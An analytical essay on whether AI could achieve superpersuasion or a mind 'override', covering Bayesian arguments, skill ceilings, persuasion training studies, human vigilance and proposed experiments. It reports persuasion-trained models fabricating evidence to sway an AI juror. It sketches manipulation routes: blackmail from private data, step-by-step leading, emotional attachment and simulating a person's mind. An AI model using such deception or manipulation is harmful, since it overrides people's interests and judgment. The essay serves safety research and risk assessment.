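Suppose there is a 10% chance that a reliable override exists, and a 50% chance that people would have found it if it did. In 1,000 possible worlds, 100 contain an override, and people find it in 50 of those. People haven't found one, which rules out these 50 worlds, so an override exists in 50 of the remaining 950, or about 5%. If people had only a 1 in 20 chance of finding it, an override would exist in 95 of the remaining 995 worlds, or about 9.5%.

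The table shows how much the failure should change the minds of people who start with different estimates.

| Initial chance that an override exists | If people would have found it 5% of the time | If 50% | If 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

The dispute is therefore largely about how thorough the search was. A discovery also had to become public for us to know about it. If half of all discoverers would have kept an override secret, a search with a 50% chance of finding one had only a 25% chance of making one public, and the lack of a known override should lower the 10% estimate only to 7.7%.

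The search was much more thorough for short phrases than for long ones. If eight billion people each speak around 16,000 words a day, they produce more than 10<sup>14</sup> words daily, while a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows only 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> three-word sequences. People repeat themselves a great deal, but if three ordinary words could make anyone obey, somebody would probably have noticed by now. But a century of talk at this rate would include fewer than 10<sup>19</sup> of the 10<sup>43</sup> possible ten-word sequences. Most of the rest are gibberish, and there is little reason to expect gibberish to control anyone.

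People have hardly looked for overrides in long conversations designed for one listener, or in videos that software has optimized frame by frame. Within a few years of researchers starting to look, software found pictures that change what people see. The failure of hypnotists and advertisers is therefore strong evidence against a short, simple override but weak evidence against a strange or highly tailored one.

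A poor search for an override leaves the initial estimate that one exists almost unchanged, so someone who started at 1% should still be near 1%. A much higher estimate needs a positive reason to think an override exists. Even then, a machine would have to find it and keep the listener's attention long enough to use it.

### Skill ceilings

Tic-tac-toe has a low skill ceiling. A child can learn to play it perfectly, and a superintelligence could then only draw against that child. The ceiling in chess is much higher. Some skeptics think high ceilings are rare and occur mainly in formal systems with clear rules and little noise. Persuaders have to deal with moods, accidents and people who push back, so greater intelligence may soon stop helping them much.

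The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They predicted, as quoted in a reader's comment on AI Snake Oil, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

Forecasting is easier to check. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, though the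 institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction hasn't failed yet, because AI has matched people rather than outperformed them, but it has closed the gap very quickly.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives about 70–30 odds that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. It estimates the highest possible score in three ways and gets 56, 65 and 85, on a scale where the best human team scores 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster about 100. The practical gain is modest. If a prediction market gave an event a 50% chance and the event then happened, forecasters with these scores would on average have given it 54%, 56% and 62%. Skill at persuasion could likewise far exceed the human level without giving anything like total control.

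People have often mistaken the limits of human skill in a field for the limits of what is possible in it. *AI is not normal technology* gives the example of the chess master David Levy, who said in 1996 that he would stake his life on Garry Kasparov beating IBM's Deep Blue six games to none. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. The post adds that human methods of predicting protein structures had leveled off at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

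The same post treats the prediction about persuasion as already failing. It cites a study in which GPT-4 beat people in most debates, as well as suicides linked to chatbots. But the prediction is still mostly untested, because winning a debate doesn't require anyone to act against their own interests, and it is unclear how much the chatbots contributed to the deaths.

Chess also shows that great skill doesn't guarantee a win from every position. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best humans could beat the computers that first overtook them if given a one-pawn handicap, and the handicap has since grown to about 2.4 pawns. In a footnote, the author reports asking the AI model Fable whether any program could beat top players after giving up its queen. Fable answered that this was impossible unless the program could arrange the pieces into an image that disrupted the human brain. The author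 found its reasoning hard to follow. Still, the exception is apt, because a persuader facing a firmly opposed listener is in a similarly bad position and could succeed only through something like an override of the listener's mind.

Measured ceilings can also depend on the format, so a limit on how persuasive short messages can be, or on the benefits of model size, is not a limit on persuasion in general. Bocconi University describes a study of 200-word messages in which larger models had no advantage once researchers accounted for whether a message was readable and on topic. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same models. They also compared two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but were trained differently after the initial stage. The newer one was 3.5 points more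 persuasive, a slightly larger gain than they would expect from a hundred times as much computation.

### Training a machine to persuade

A chess program can learn from millions of games because the result of each is clear as soon as it ends. Some skeptics say that developers can't train for persuasion because nobody can score it this way, and that counting likes or views is no substitute.

Researchers can measure changes in opinion by asking people for their views before and after an attempt to persuade them, as Anthropic does. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a project that used real tweets instead. Researchers trained one model to explain why some tweets had done better than others, then used its explanations to train a small model, which became more persuasive than models like GPT-4. Some training methods also worked in the British political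 experiments, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant gain from training models to imitate 9,000 of the most successful conversations.

Human volunteers are slow and expensive, so developers may also let a model practice on another AI. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, did this with criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One model played the prosecutor and could use only the recorded evidence. Another played a juror, who started at a 10% chance of conviction and updated that estimate after each of three arguments. The researchers rewarded the prosecutor for raising the estimate. Before training, two small models raised it by 49 and 37 percentage points. After 100 rounds of training, both raised it by 86 points, which left the juror almost certain to convict.

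The prosecutors also invented more evidence. When they faced the stubborn juror, their fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Wei and colleagues found that honest methods such as logical argument also went with larger shifts, but the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest methods, so much of the improvement may have been deception. The prosecutors may also have learned the quirks of an AI juror, so the study doesn't show that people would be as easy to convince.

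The measurement problem is much more serious for override. A model can learn from small changes in opinion because nearly every conversation produces some change, but if only one attempt in a million makes someone do what they firmly oppose, the model has almost nothing to learn from. A company with a billion users could run a million attempts, but people also do surprising things for their own reasons. If one person in 100,000 would have done the act anyway, there would be about ten coincidences for every real success.

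Training could get around this if resistance weakens by degrees. A model might first learn to overcome mild reluctance, then stronger reluctance, and eventually firm refusal. But if firm refusal works differently from reluctance, practice on easier cases would never teach the model to overcome it. Nobody has tested which is true, and much of the disagreement about superpersuasion depends on it.

### Whether people adapt

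The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most writers assume. He reasons that if listening to others had usually harmed the listener, people would have evolved to stop listening. Instead they evolved what he calls open vigilance, which lets them accept useful information and reject most of what conflicts with their beliefs or comes from someone they have no reason to trust. He points out that propaganda and political campaigns mostly fail to change minds, and work best when they repeat what the audience already thinks.

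Mercier argues that someone too tired or confused to think should become more stubborn, because people reject unfamiliar claims by default and careful thought allows them to accept more. He cites the poor results of brainwashing in the Korean War. His view contradicts the common idea of an arms race between persuaders' tricks and listeners' defenses, in which exhausting or distracting people would disable their defenses and leave them credulous. If Mercier is right, an attack that shut down a person's judgment would not make them obey.

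Critics such as the philosopher Kourken Michaelian doubt that listeners are so vigilant. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments and found that people told lies from truths with an average accuracy of 54%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Michaelian concludes that communication is reliable mainly because most speakers are honest, which would be poor protection against a dishonest machine. Mercier answers that people rarely judge honesty from a speaker's manner, and instead consider whether the claim is plausible, what the speaker stands to gain and how the speaker has behaved before.

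Mercier's side of this argument is stronger for claims that people can check and that matter to them. His evolutionary argument is less reassuring about AI, because people's vigilance evolved to deal with other people. A long, thoughtful letter from a person is some evidence that they care, since it takes effort to write, but a chatbot can send one to everybody. Vigilance that works well on average can also fail in particular cases, as it did for the innocent students who signed confessions.

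Societies also adapt to manipulation, but they have to notice it first. Adaptation therefore protects them best against a method used repeatedly on many people. It would do little for the first victims, or for a single executive whom an AI targeted with a method it never used again.

A reader of AI Snake Oil argues that someone who notices an obstacle to their goals will study it and change how they think, so a persuader must keep adjusting to them. The reader compares this to the halting problem, the proof that no program can work out for every other program whether it will ever stop. The point about adaptation is sensible, but the comparison doesn't show that any particular person is hard to predict, since many individual programs are easy to predict and so are many people.

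### Ways around the limits

With personal data, the persuader would know more about its listeners. Knowing a few facts about each listener added very little to persuasion in the British experiments, but years of private messages might reveal what someone wants, fears or is ashamed of. A machine could use this to persuade people, by making better arguments or choosing the right moment, or to coerce them through blackmail.

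Data might also reveal inconsistencies in what someone wants. Suppose a person prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a little for each improvement. A trader could lead them around this circle forever, taking money for each trade with their agreement. Similarly, a machine might lead someone by small, acceptable steps to an act they would have refused at the outset. If they no longer oppose the act when they do it, this is persuasion rather than override, though the difference may not matter much to the victim.

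A long relationship gives the persuader more time and may change what the listener wants. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, so someone who talks to a chatbot every day could be persuaded again before the earlier effect had faded. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines a likeable AI that gets several talented people attached to it and has them work together on its behalf. The reader adds that the young engineers who would be most useful seem unusually resistant to such attachments. Anyone recruited this way would be helping willingly, but the relationship might become coercive if they came to depend on the AI and it threatened to leave.

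Simulation would do more to help a machine find an override, if one exists. Another reader of the post suggests copying a person's mind in software and testing arguments on the copy, which would allow unlimited attempts without making the real person suspicious. But the machine would have to build the copy from what it could observe through the channel, which reveals little about a brain. A model based on someone's messages might predict their opinions well but be wrong about how they would react to something they had never encountered.

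Searching would make such errors worse, because the machine would pick out the messages the copy was most wrong about. Suppose one message in a million is an override, and the copy flags all of these but also wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand. Only about one flagged message in a thousand would work on the real person. The machine would again make hundreds of failed attempts on someone who could leave.

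### Evidence that would change minds

A fair test needs people who firmly want to refuse something harmless. Researchers could give each volunteer £50 to keep unless they typed a particular word during an hour's conversation with an AI. The researchers would forbid the AI to lie, threaten or offer anything in return, and would check the transcripts for violations. For comparison, other volunteers would talk to a skilled human persuader or to an AI that did not try to persuade them.

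The most informative result would be the largest sum at which half the volunteers still gave in, and how it changed as models improved. If that sum stayed near £1 across generations of models, skeptics would have good evidence that the limit is in the listener. If it rose from £1 to £50 and then to £500, they should start to worry. Volunteers might give in because they thought the researchers wanted them to, so the researchers should say plainly that they hope everyone keeps the money. Losing £500 is also far less serious than most of what people fear an AI could make them do.

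Variations on this test could help locate the limits:

- For the listener, some volunteers could end the conversation whenever they liked and keep the money, while others would forfeit it by leaving early.
- For the channel, the AI could use text, speech or video.
- For the persuader, researchers could vary the AI's speed, its knowledge of the volunteer and the number of sessions.

Another experiment would train a model to persuade people to hand over only small sums of money, then test it on larger ones. Success with the larger sums would suggest that resistance weakens by degrees, which would support those who expect training to lead to override. If more training helped only with small sums, that would support the skeptics. Neither result would much reassure people who think even a slight advantage in persuasion is dangerous. They care more about whether AI starts winning over executives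 and officials whose decisions affect everyone else.

Volunteers for all of these tests would know that an AI was trying to influence them, and they could stop at any time. Researchers should exclude people with a history of psychosis, and anyone prone to seizures if the test uses video. Covert experiments are more realistic but harder to defend. In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum without telling its users. The AI sometimes posed as a person, such as a trauma counselor. The users had come to the forum to have their views challenged, but they hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment.

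Even if every volunteer gave full consent, a successful test could be dangerous, because transcripts of an AI persuading people to give up £500 would be good training data for anyone who wanted to build another such AI. Researchers should therefore decide who may see the transcripts before the test begins.
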